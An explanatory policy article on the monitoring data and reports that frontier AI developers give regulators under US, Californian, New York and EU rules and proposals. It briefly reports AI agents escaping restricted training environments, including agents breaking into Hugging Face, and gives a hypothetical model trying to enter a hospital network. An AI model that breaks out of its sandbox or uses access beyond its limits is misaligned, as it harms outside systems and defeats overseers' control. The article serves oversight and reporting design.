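# Pre-agreed monitoring data that AI developers provide to regulators

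## What pre-agreed monitoring data are and why regulators want them

Pre-agreed monitoring data are facts and measurements about AI models that a developer provides to a regulator on terms set in advance. The two agree on what the developer will send, in what form, how often, and which events it must report immediately. The arrangement mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Aviation, finance and healthcare have long had comparable reporting systems. In AI the practice is new, and many of its parts exist only as proposals.

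AI developers hold almost all the evidence about their models. A developer knows how much computing power went into a model, which safety tests it failed, and what happened when employees first used it. Outsiders see only the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish. Staff may use a strong new model for weeks or months before the public learns of it, and without a reporting arrangement, regulators may learn of it no sooner than the public. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". They note that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act failed to address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products.

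Public disclosure gives regulators only some of the information they lack. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on their openness. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigations and 15% for the effects of models after release. The scores are based on reports that the developers themselves submitted.

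### The basic terms

Laws and proposals word these terms differently, but the following meanings cover the common ground. The examples are hypothetical.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine report | Information that a developer sends on a fixed schedule or at a fixed stage of a model's life, whether or not anything has gone wrong | A notice every 15 April listing the large training runs planned for the next six months |
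| Incident report | A notice that a developer sends because a defined event has happened | A notice that an intruder has copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model |
| Near miss | An event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one | A model under test tries to enter a hospital's network, and a firewall stops it |
| Indicator | A quantity that a developer measures repeatedly because it is thought to track a risk or the strength of a safeguard | The share of dangerous requests that a model answers in a fixed monthly test |
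| Alert threshold | The value of an indicator at which the developer must tell the regulator | An answer rate of 2% on that test |
| Automatic reporting channel | A link that sends agreed data from a developer's systems to a regulator without a person deciding each time | A program that transmits the test score as soon as the test ends |

When a measurement crosses an alert threshold, the developer only has to tell the regulator. By the time it reaches an action threshold, the developer must already have a safeguard, a pause or some other measure in place. In the example, the developer might have to notify the regulator at 2% and have restricted access to the model by the time the rate reaches 5%.

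### Reporting and information sharing

Companies also share safety information with governments and each other without being required to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this practice from incident reporting. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper describes incident reporting as a one-way notification from a company to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law or order requires it. It describes information sharing as continuous, generally voluntary, multidirectional and dependent on trust. For example, a company is sharing information if it briefs an agency about a puzzling test result because both find the conversation useful, but it is reporting an incident if it notifies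 the agency because a statute covers that event.

The Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. By May 2026 the members had piloted the agreement among themselves, and the Forum was still exploring how to include governments.

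The Forum's scheme treats reporting as a reaction to an event and does not include routine reports. Routine reports still count as reporting, because the information goes only from the company to the regulator and the company cannot skip a report when it has bad news.

It is harder to decide how near misses should be reported. The Frontier Model Forum prefers to leave them mostly to voluntary channels, because broad mandatory triggers could bury serious reports under trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Kolt and colleagues instead include near misses among the things developers would report. The Forum's members would bear the burden of a mandatory rule, so its preference is unsurprising, but its concern about volume is fair. With a purely voluntary channel, however, a regulator cannot tell a company that had no near misses from one that did not disclose them.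 Including a count of near misses in each routine report would partly address both concerns, since it would not require an urgent notice for every event.

### Where in a model's life the data arise

Training usually starts with pre-training, in which a neural network repeatedly predicts the next fragment in a very large body of text and other material. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to improve the predictions slightly. This stage produces figures for training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train the model) and records of the hardware and data.

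In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, people or software score the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. At this stage the developer can see how the model gets its scores, including through unintended shortcuts.

During both stages, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. Staff can run and test a checkpoint much as they would a finished model, so a rule that requires test results for "a model" must specify which checkpoints it covers.

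Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. It includes red-teaming, in which testers use an adversary's methods to find flaws. Developers may evaluate checkpoints during training, the finished model before release, and the same model months later, so a test score means little without a record of which version was tested.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before release and sometimes without any release. It can include AI research automation, the use of AI systems to build and improve AI systems. Reporting duties that begin at release do not cover this stage, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a separate set of disclosures for it.

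Developers release models in two main ways. They can offer a model through an interface they control, which lets them keep measuring use and misuse, or they can publish the weights for anyone to download. Once the weights are published, developers cannot see most of what users do, so they cannot report it to regulators even if required to.

Developers run AI agents across these stages: in training, in evaluations, in their own offices and in products. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Agent logs record actions as well as text, and they can reveal control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator.

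### The 2023 executive order and the 2024 proposed rule

The United States attempted a federal reporting scheme in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could also perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report on three subjects:

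- current and planned training, and the security around it
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and any measures taken in response

Until Commerce set other criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained primarily on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute.

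Commerce began with a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Its Bureau of Industry and Security then published a proposed rule for a permanent procedure on 11 September (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would email the Bureau a notice of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The Bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer follow-up questions. The Bureau expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year.

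The six-month look-ahead mattered because a large training run could begin and end between two quarterly notices, and a report covering only past activity would then reach the government after the model existed. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second reaches 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. At 40% of that speed, it needs about 29 days.

The proposal set when companies would report but left open much of what they would report. The Bureau named broad topics and would send the questions, with instructions on the form of the answers, only after a company had filed a notice. The order had the same weakness. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that it never required companies to perform specific evaluations or to report when particular capabilities emerged. A company that had not tested whether its model could copy itself to other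 machines had no result to report.

Neither scheme lasted. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, the date of the copy used for the AGORA policy tracker's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This halted both the proposed rulemaking and the duty to submit test results, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. The duty had been in force until that day, but little was publicly known about how the confidential exchanges had worked, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025). Outsiders therefore have almost no basis for judging whether the data were useful.

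Federal policy has since relied on voluntary cooperation. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine new models before other trusted partners get access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Binding duties now come from other sources, such as California's SB 53.

### A fuller list of contents

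While the Commerce proposal was pending, Kolt and colleagues from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind published a more detailed framework for what developers should report and to whom. It sorts the information into three categories. The first, development and deployment, covers current and upcoming training runs, computing power, training objectives and usage trends. Only governments would receive this information, because competitors could exploit it. The second, risks and harms, covers test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. The third, mitigations, covers safeguards, security standards and internal review, including failures of those procedures. Information about risks and mitigations would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports.

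The appendices list specific items under these headings for cybersecurity and biosecurity. For instance, a developer would tell the government where its training data centres are and report any incident in which its model discovered a new software vulnerability. The categories overlap. A technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and part of what makes the model capable, so it is unclear whether rival companies should see it.

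Kolt and colleagues leave the timing of reports open. They ask whether reports should be due a set number of days before or after release, or when a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk, which they note may be harder to define. The framework also doesn't set numerical alert thresholds for its categories. A regulator that adopted it would have a good list of subjects but would still need to choose the measurements.

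### What advance agreement adds, and what it costs

The first benefit of agreeing on data in advance, rather than asking questions when something goes wrong, is that the regulator gets figures it can compare across companies and over time. For example, neural networks constantly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, and the Commerce proposal specified that this step counts as two operations. A run with 6 × 10²⁵ such steps would then total 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and require a notice, but a company that counted each step once would have placed the same run below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum says that when definitions of incidents are vague, companies interpret them differently and their reports are no longer comparable.

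Agreeing on the data in advance also prevents some arguments during a crisis. Under the deadlines in the Commerce proposal, a first set of answers and one round of clarification could take 37 days, even with a cooperative company. That is tolerable for a quarterly survey but far too slow for an emergency. If both sides have already settled which logs and test results the developer will send, they can spend the first hours dealing with the event.

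Pre-agreed reporting also lets a regulator learn from a missing report. Under the Commerce proposal, a company that had filed a notice would have had to either declare new large runs or clusters in each of the next seven quarters or confirm by email that it had none. If it did neither, the Bureau could have pursued it for a breach. But a company that had never filed a notice would have owed no such confirmation, so its silence could have meant either that it had nothing to report or that it was ignoring the rule.

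Fixed lists become outdated, however. The 2023 order defined a large cluster as machines in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Less than a year later, Commerce proposed raising the figure to 300 and dropping the single-site condition. A deeper problem, identified in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), is that rules based on training compute become less effective as developers rely less on ever-larger pre-training runs. For example, if a model improves by using more computation on each answer, its training total will not reflect the gain. Revising the list regularly helps, but each change of definition interrupts the series of comparable data that makes the list useful.

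A developer could also train a model to do well on the reported test without making it safer in general, or treat the agreed items as the most it will ever disclose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* concedes that developers could treat any proposed standard as "a ceiling rather than a floor". Kolt and colleagues raise the possibility that a legal duty to disclose test results will deter some developers from testing rigorously. A duty to run named tests would weaken the incentive to avoid rigorous testing, but someone would then have to keep the tests current and hard to game.

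## Who must report and what current laws collect routinely

Ideally, a reporting law would cover the developers of dangerous models, but nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has trained and tested it. Most laws therefore start with the amount of compute used in training, which a developer can estimate beforehand. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and California at 10²⁶. Some laws and bills also set a threshold for company size, such as revenue or AI spending, so that small companies avoid the heavier duties.

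### Calculating a model's training compute

For an ordinary neural network, a common approximation gives the compute used in pre-training:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights, and the tokens are the fragments of text or other data it trains on. The model uses about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

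Pre-training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10¹¹) on 30 trillion tokens (3 × 10¹³) would take 6 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but 36% of California's. To reach California's threshold of 10²⁶, the developer would have to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens.

If the run lasts 100 days at constant speed, it performs 3.6 × 10²³ operations a day and passes the EU's threshold on about day 28. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the threshold or when the developer knows that it will. Counting from day 28, the notice would be due by day 42, with 58 days of training left. But a company that planned the whole run would have known the total in advance, so its two weeks would have started earlier, possibly before training began.

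California's SB 53 also applies before a model is finished. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with 10²⁶ operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees of AI companies.

### Adding a test of company size

SB 53 divides these developers into two groups. All of them must report serious incidents, but only "large" ones, with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of risk. A company with ample funding but little revenue could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without having to send California those summaries. Revenue is a reasonable guide to how much paperwork a company can afford, but what the company can build depends more on how much it spends.

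The EU's safety requirements apply to any company, regardless of revenue, that has used 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU. The European AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can grant waivers.

### Routine duties in current law

The main routine duties in California, New York and the EU are as follows.

| Law and duty | Trigger | Content | Frequency | Recipient and publicity | Start |
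|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: safety framework | 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | How the developer assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and secures model weights | Standing document | Public, on the developer's website | January 2026 |
| California SB 53: internal-use summary | Same | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its frontier models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | California Office of Emergency Services; confidential | January 2026 |
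| California SB 53: transparency report | 10²⁶ operations | Basic facts about the model; large developers add their risk assessments | With each new or substantially modified model | Public, on the developer's website | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended: safety framework | Similar to California's | More detailed than California's framework | Standing document | Public | 1 January 2027 |
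| EU AI Act: notification | 10²⁵ operations | Notice that a model meets or will meet the threshold | Once per model, within two weeks | European Commission | August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice: model report | A model above the EU threshold, from a developer that has signed the Code | The model, its risks and the measures taken against them | Before release, then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | AI Office; the developer publishes a summary where necessary | August 2025 |

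Of these duties, California's quarterly summary is the most relevant to regular monitoring, because it is due even when the developer releases nothing. It also covers internal deployment. However, the statute requires a summary of "any assessment" without listing what an assessment must measure. A developer can also set a different reasonable schedule by writing to the Office of Emergency Services. It could choose to report every six months, for example, and the Office would have to argue that this was unreasonable if it wanted the information sooner.

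New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53 but with more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports. Illinois has enacted a frontier safety statute, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, groups all three state laws as closely related.

In Europe, the AI Act sets the basic obligations, and following the Code of Practice is one way to meet them. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies. According to the Commission's guidelines, companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The AI Office may have to ask them individual questions to get the information that signatories provide in a model report. The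 Commission was due to begin enforcing these rules in August 2026, a year after it first expected signatories to follow the Code.

The risks covered also differ. According to Kodama and Chen, California and the EU both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. The EU's Code adds harmful manipulation, and California adds crimes that an AI system commits autonomously, such as extortion and theft. Neither list has a separate entry for AI research automation, although a developer could discuss it under loss of control. A company operating in both places therefore cannot simply send the same risk assessment to both regulators.

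### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports from developers. The bill has three tiers, and each higher tier includes the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main routine duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model |
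| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months | Publish a safety framework, send quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, register annually and undergo an annual audit |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports to the government at least every six months |

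The bill's compute total includes the original training run, fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning. The hypothetical model above would therefore cross the threshold if its developer used a further 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning. AI spending counts regardless of how the company accounts for it, so a company could not leave a tier by recording training costs as a long-term investment.

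The federal bill's quarterly summary is close to California's, but a developer that wants another schedule would need the Under Secretary's agreement, whereas in California it only has to tell the state. A large developer would also have to register, naming its owners and three points of contact, which would give the government useful information before any emergency. It could not legally develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration.

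The report on each new model would include its intended uses, the restrictions on it, and the methods and results of its risk assessments. A developer could redact trade secrets or security details from the public version but would have to send the Under Secretary the full text. The bill also requires a machine-readable format, meaning one that software can process directly, but the wording is unclear because it applies this requirement to "summaries" in a subsection that otherwise describes full reports. It does not extend the requirement to the quarterly summaries, where a series of comparable figures would be most useful.

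Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It had not become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records its referral to two House committees. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, including risk transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full revised text by the end of November, so the tiers and reporting duties could still change.

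The revision affects how many sets of reports a developer must prepare. If stronger state laws survive, a developer may have to report to the Under Secretary and several states at once. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a panel discussion of this issue. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued for one consistent national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that Congress should match the strongest state protections rather than broadly eliminate them. These aims are compatible for reporting, because a federal agency could require one demanding report and states could accept copies of it.

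The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the incoming Democratic majorities to press for frontier model safety laws, but considers the laws' scope and timing uncertain because a Republican president would still have to sign them.

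### ARI's plan for quarterly figures

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), relies more on numerical thresholds. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. These developers would publish safety frameworks that meet federal minimum standards and file confidential reports on AI research automation. ARI singles out research automation because it could speed up progress in every other area of risk and outpace the regulator's review cycle.

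The plan's timetable is modeled on American securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly reports and promptly disclose important events in between. An AI developer would report each quarter and file a notice within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it had automated its research.

Each quarterly report would have to include measurements that an examiner could check. One of ARI's examples is the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each of four categories of research. If a developer used 1,000 units of computing power on one category and autonomous agents used 300 of them, it would report 30%, and the next report would show whether the share had risen. Another example is the share of the AI systems' output that a person has examined. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the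 systems had replaced, but only as a supplement.

Developers would also report on the quality of human oversight. ARI's test covers whether people can intervene before the company uses an AI system's work, whether they have enough time and information to check it, and whether the review process gives them real control over the system's decisions. Assessing these three points would require some judgement, but sampling rates would help a regulator notice a reviewer who approved thousands of changes a day.

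ARI sensibly leaves the measurement rules to later regulations, but its plan doesn't define a material change. Without a numerical threshold, one company might file a notice when the autonomous share rises from 30% to 35%, while another waits until it has doubled. As of December 2026, the plan was still a proposal, and ARI had said its support for any bill would depend on the wording.

Whether a developer must report every quarter would depend on which test of company size applies. Suppose a company has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Over three years, it has spent $3 billion on AI development, including $1 billion on training in the past year, and earned only $40 million in revenue. It would owe no quarterly summaries in California, because its revenue is too low, or under the FRONTIER Act, because the large tier requires more than $50 million in revenue as well as high spending.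 Only ARI's plan would make it report every quarter. Removing the revenue condition from the federal bill's large tier would extend the quarterly requirement to heavily funded developers with little revenue.

### Prose assessments and the case for flexibility

Under current laws, regulators mostly receive written assessments from the developers themselves. These laws use numerical thresholds to determine which companies must report, but SB 53 does not specify any measurement that a quarterly summary must contain. The jurisdictions have no common reporting format.

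For example, a developer could write in March that its agents had limited access to internal systems and that the risk remained low, then write the same in June even if the share of its code written by agents had doubled since March. The June summary could be accurate but omit this change, so the state would not see it. A second company could give detailed figures calculated by its own method, and the state would be unable to compare the two companies.

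There is a serious case for leaving companies this freedom. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law and can adapt as models and safety practices change. The Commerce Department proposed a new definition of a large computing cluster less than a year after the first, which supports his argument. Companies can also use a written assessment to explain a new kind of failure that nobody has yet found a way to measure. The workload is manageable too, since officials would have 60 summaries a year to read if 15 companies, the most that Commerce expected its rule to cover, each sent four.

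SB 53 also gives some legal force to measurements that companies choose for themselves. A large developer must follow its published framework, so it can be fined for skipping a test that it promised there to run before each release. But because each developer writes its own framework, it can keep its enforceable obligations small by promising little, and different companies' promises may not be comparable.

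King prefers independent verification, but that would not settle which measurements to use. Under the bill, each organisation seeking a licence would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, subject to the Under Secretary's approval. Two approved organisations could still assess two developers in different ways, so their reports might be more trustworthy than the developers' own but still hard to compare.

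The argument for flexibility is therefore strongest when measurements are written into a statute, which a legislature may take years to amend, and much weaker when they are set by regulation. An agency could require a short table of defined figures alongside each written assessment and revise the definitions every year. ARI's plan comes close to this. It would put broad categories in the statute and leave the measurement rules to the regulator. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary prescribe formats for reports but would not require her to. Requiring her to prescribe them would let regulators compare companies while preserving most of the flexibility that King values.

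### What training-compute thresholds miss

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three developments that make training compute a weaker guide to what a model can do. A model can reason at greater length or produce many answers and choose among them. Developers can connect a modest model to tools and memory to make a more capable agent. They can compress capabilities that once required a data centre into small models that run on consumer hardware.

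The hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters illustrates the first case. It uses about two operations per parameter to generate each token, or 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model writes 1,000 drafts of 10,000 tokens each and picks the best, it uses 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is 10,000 times as many. The second answer may be far better, but the model's training compute is 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in both cases.

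Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in a system that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. The second system would fall below both the Californian and the European thresholds. The hundredfold reduction is an illustration, and he offers no measurement to support it. He also cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to stay under a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model and reusing parts of earlier ones.

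Two things limit this gap. Extra computation costs money each time someone uses the model, so a developer that saves on training may spend more later, especially if the model has many users. Frontier companies are also likely to train at least one model above the threshold, and some of their duties then cover how they use that model. California's quarterly summaries, for example, cover risks from internal use, but only of a developer's frontier models. They would not cover a smaller model that the same company ran with a great deal of computation per task.

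Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are still useful for an initial screening but cannot regulate what happens after training. This seems right, since no other measure is as easy to apply before a model exists. Regulators also need a way to cover models that the screening misses. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can already designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. ARI would require the regulator to review its compute threshold regularly and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

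The FRONTIER Act is less adaptable. It requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models posing catastrophic risk and to account for efficiency gains, but it only allows her to raise the thresholds. If better methods made a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations as dangerous as today's models at 10²⁶, Congress would have to amend the Act to cover it.

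## Choosing routine data about training runs and released models

A developer could send a regulator thousands of figures about a model, but most would be of little use, and someone would have to define, check and protect each of them. Before adding a signal to a routine report, a regulator can ask five questions:

- Which decision would it change? If no plausible value would lead the regulator to ask a question, order a test or revise a rule, the signal is not worth collecting.
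- Can developers measure it the same way each time?
- Does it lead or lag the risk? A leading signal changes before harm is likely, and a lagging one changes afterwards.
- How easily could a developer improve the figure without reducing the risk?
- What would disclosure expose, such as trade secrets, security weaknesses or users' private data?

The number of safety tests that a company ran last quarter is a poor signal, because the company could split one test into ten, and a regulator would do nothing differently on hearing of 60 tests instead of 40. The share of dangerous requests that a model answers in a fixed monthly test is a better one. A rise would justify asking for a repair, and the test is the same each month, although the developer could train the model on the test questions. Few signals do well on all five questions. A lagging signal such as confirmed misuse can still be worth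 having, because the regulator can use it to check whether the leading signals were reliable.

### What developers could share before training

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, including "before and during training". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight things the companies could disclose before a run begins. All eight are leading signals, since the model does not exist yet. The table applies the other four questions to each.

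| Item on Belfield's list | Decision it could change | Consistent measurement | How it could mislead | What disclosure exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | When to reserve staff for testing | Easy, once the parties define "start" and "end" | Later training stages may continue after the declared end | Release plans |
| Expected compute | Whether legal duties will apply | Easy, with a common counting rule | The total may omit reinforcement learning | Costs and likely performance |
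| Pre-training data | Whether to order specialist tests, for example in biology | Easy for size, harder for content | Broad categories can hide sensitive material | Valuable datasets, and possible evidence for copyright lawsuits |
| Expected capability and risk level | Which safeguards must be ready | Possible only with shared tests | A very wide forecast is almost never wrong | Likely performance |
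| Plan for monitoring the run | Whether to ask for more frequent tests | Difficult, because plans are prose | The company may not follow the plan | Gaps in its defences |
| Location, owner, energy source and capacity of the cluster | Which sites need protection, and whom to question | Easy | The company may add machines elsewhere | Targets for attackers, and costs |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Whether the company needs help or stricter controls | Partial, using a scale such as RAND's five security levels | Staff may ignore controls that exist on paper | Routes for attackers |
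| Internal and external evaluators, with their time and resources | Whether to seek longer or more independent testing | Easy for weeks and staff, harder for quality of access | Evaluators may have plenty of time but poor access | Very little |

Belfield argues that the burden would be small because companies already hold all this information. That is convincing for dates, compute and clusters, but less so for expected capability. A company may have a forecast based on private tests, and making it comparable with other companies' forecasts for a regulator would take real work.

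He is more tentative about publication. For most of the commercially sensitive items, he sets out the benefits and drawbacks without deciding which are greater. For example, publishing the dates of a training run would give schools and job centres time to prepare for a more capable model, but it would also help competitors plan their own releases. For security, he suggests that a company tell the public only whether its protection is sufficient and give governments the details. He thinks secrecy about location will matter less as clusters grow, because satellite images already reveal large sites and their power supplies.

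The list of evaluators is probably the easiest item to publish, and it allows a simple check later. If a company announces before training that an outside group will have eight weeks to test the model, anyone can compare that promise with the time the group reports having had.

### Checking the figures against one another

Several of these items are more useful together. Belfield points out that dates, compute, data and expected capability should be roughly in proportion because of scaling laws, which are experimentally observed patterns in how a model's performance improves with more compute and data. A mismatch gives the regulator a reason to ask questions, though it does not prove that the company misreported anything.

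Suppose a company declares a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. If the company has also declared an expected total of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about a sixth of that figure, the regulator can ask why before the run begins. Other projects may be sharing the cluster, or the company may expect long interruptions.

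This kind of check is better at catching mistakes than deception, because one company supplies all the numbers and could make them agree. Automatically collected records could provide stronger evidence, within limits.

Expected capability is the hardest part of the comparison. Scaling laws are most reliable for forecasting how well a model will predict text, which researchers often express as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI released data on how its models' perplexity had changed over time. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that the company wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has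 reached an agreed threshold.

Perplexity would need careful definition before it could go into a routine report, because models divide text into tokens differently. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to 3 bits of uncertainty per token, because 2³ = 8. If one model's tokens average four characters and another's average five, that perplexity works out at 0.75 bits per character for the first model and 0.6 for the second, which means the second predicts the text better. Companies would therefore have to report bits per character on the same text. They would also have to keep that text out of training, or the model could memorise it. Even then, perplexity can miss what reinforcement learning adds, because a model may become much better at hacking without becoming better at predicting ordinary prose.

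### Test results during training

Forecasts can be wrong, so a regulator also needs figures from the run itself. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a menu of possible company practices, suggests an update at each evaluation checkpoint with test results, any dangerous capabilities that have emerged and whether the developer expected them. Developers already schedule such tests in their own safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

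One option is to test a model each time its training compute doubles, but this leaves long gaps between tests late in the run. For a 100-day run at constant speed that ends at 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, tests at 10²⁵, 2 × 10²⁵, 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ would fall on about days 6, 13, 25 and 50. The next test would come on day 100, when training was over. Also requiring a test at least every 14 days would prevent these gaps. Reinforcement learning needs its own schedule, because it can change a model's behaviour substantially without doubling the total compute.

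Regulators can use forecasts to identify an unplanned jump. Suppose a developer predicts that its finished model will solve 20–30% of a set of 100 hacking problems, and a checkpoint halfway through the run solves 45%. The standard error of that score, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. The score is 15 points above the top of the forecast, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. A change in the test might still explain it, for instance if staff gave the model better tools or more attempts, so the developer should report the testing conditions with the score.

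A developer could avoid ever reporting a surprise by forecasting a range as wide as 5–95%. To discourage this, the regulator could require each range to have an 80% chance of containing the result, and record how often the results fall inside. If 20 independent results in a row did, the ranges were probably too wide, because this would happen only about 1% of the time with true 80% ranges.

### Agents' access, pauses and restarts

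In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Afterwards, OpenAI stopped all work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It later restored a more restricted way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. By November, OpenAI had concluded that frontier training should have no live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

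The access that agents have during reinforcement learning is a good early indicator of risk, because it limits how much damage they could do before anyone sees them misbehave. A developer could report how many training environments fall into each of four levels: no code execution, code execution without a network, access to an approved list of services, and live internet access. If environments moved from the second level to live internet access, the regulator would be justified in asking about it immediately.

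These labels describe what the developer intended, and an agent may find a way around the restrictions. An environment with no internet connection may still use a shared service, such as a stored copy of web pages, with a flaw that an agent could exploit. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape its training environments and reach the live internet. Reporting the number of escapes and attempts would show how accurate the labels are. The details of a successful escape are dangerous to disclose, so the routine report should contain only the totals and the date of each repair.

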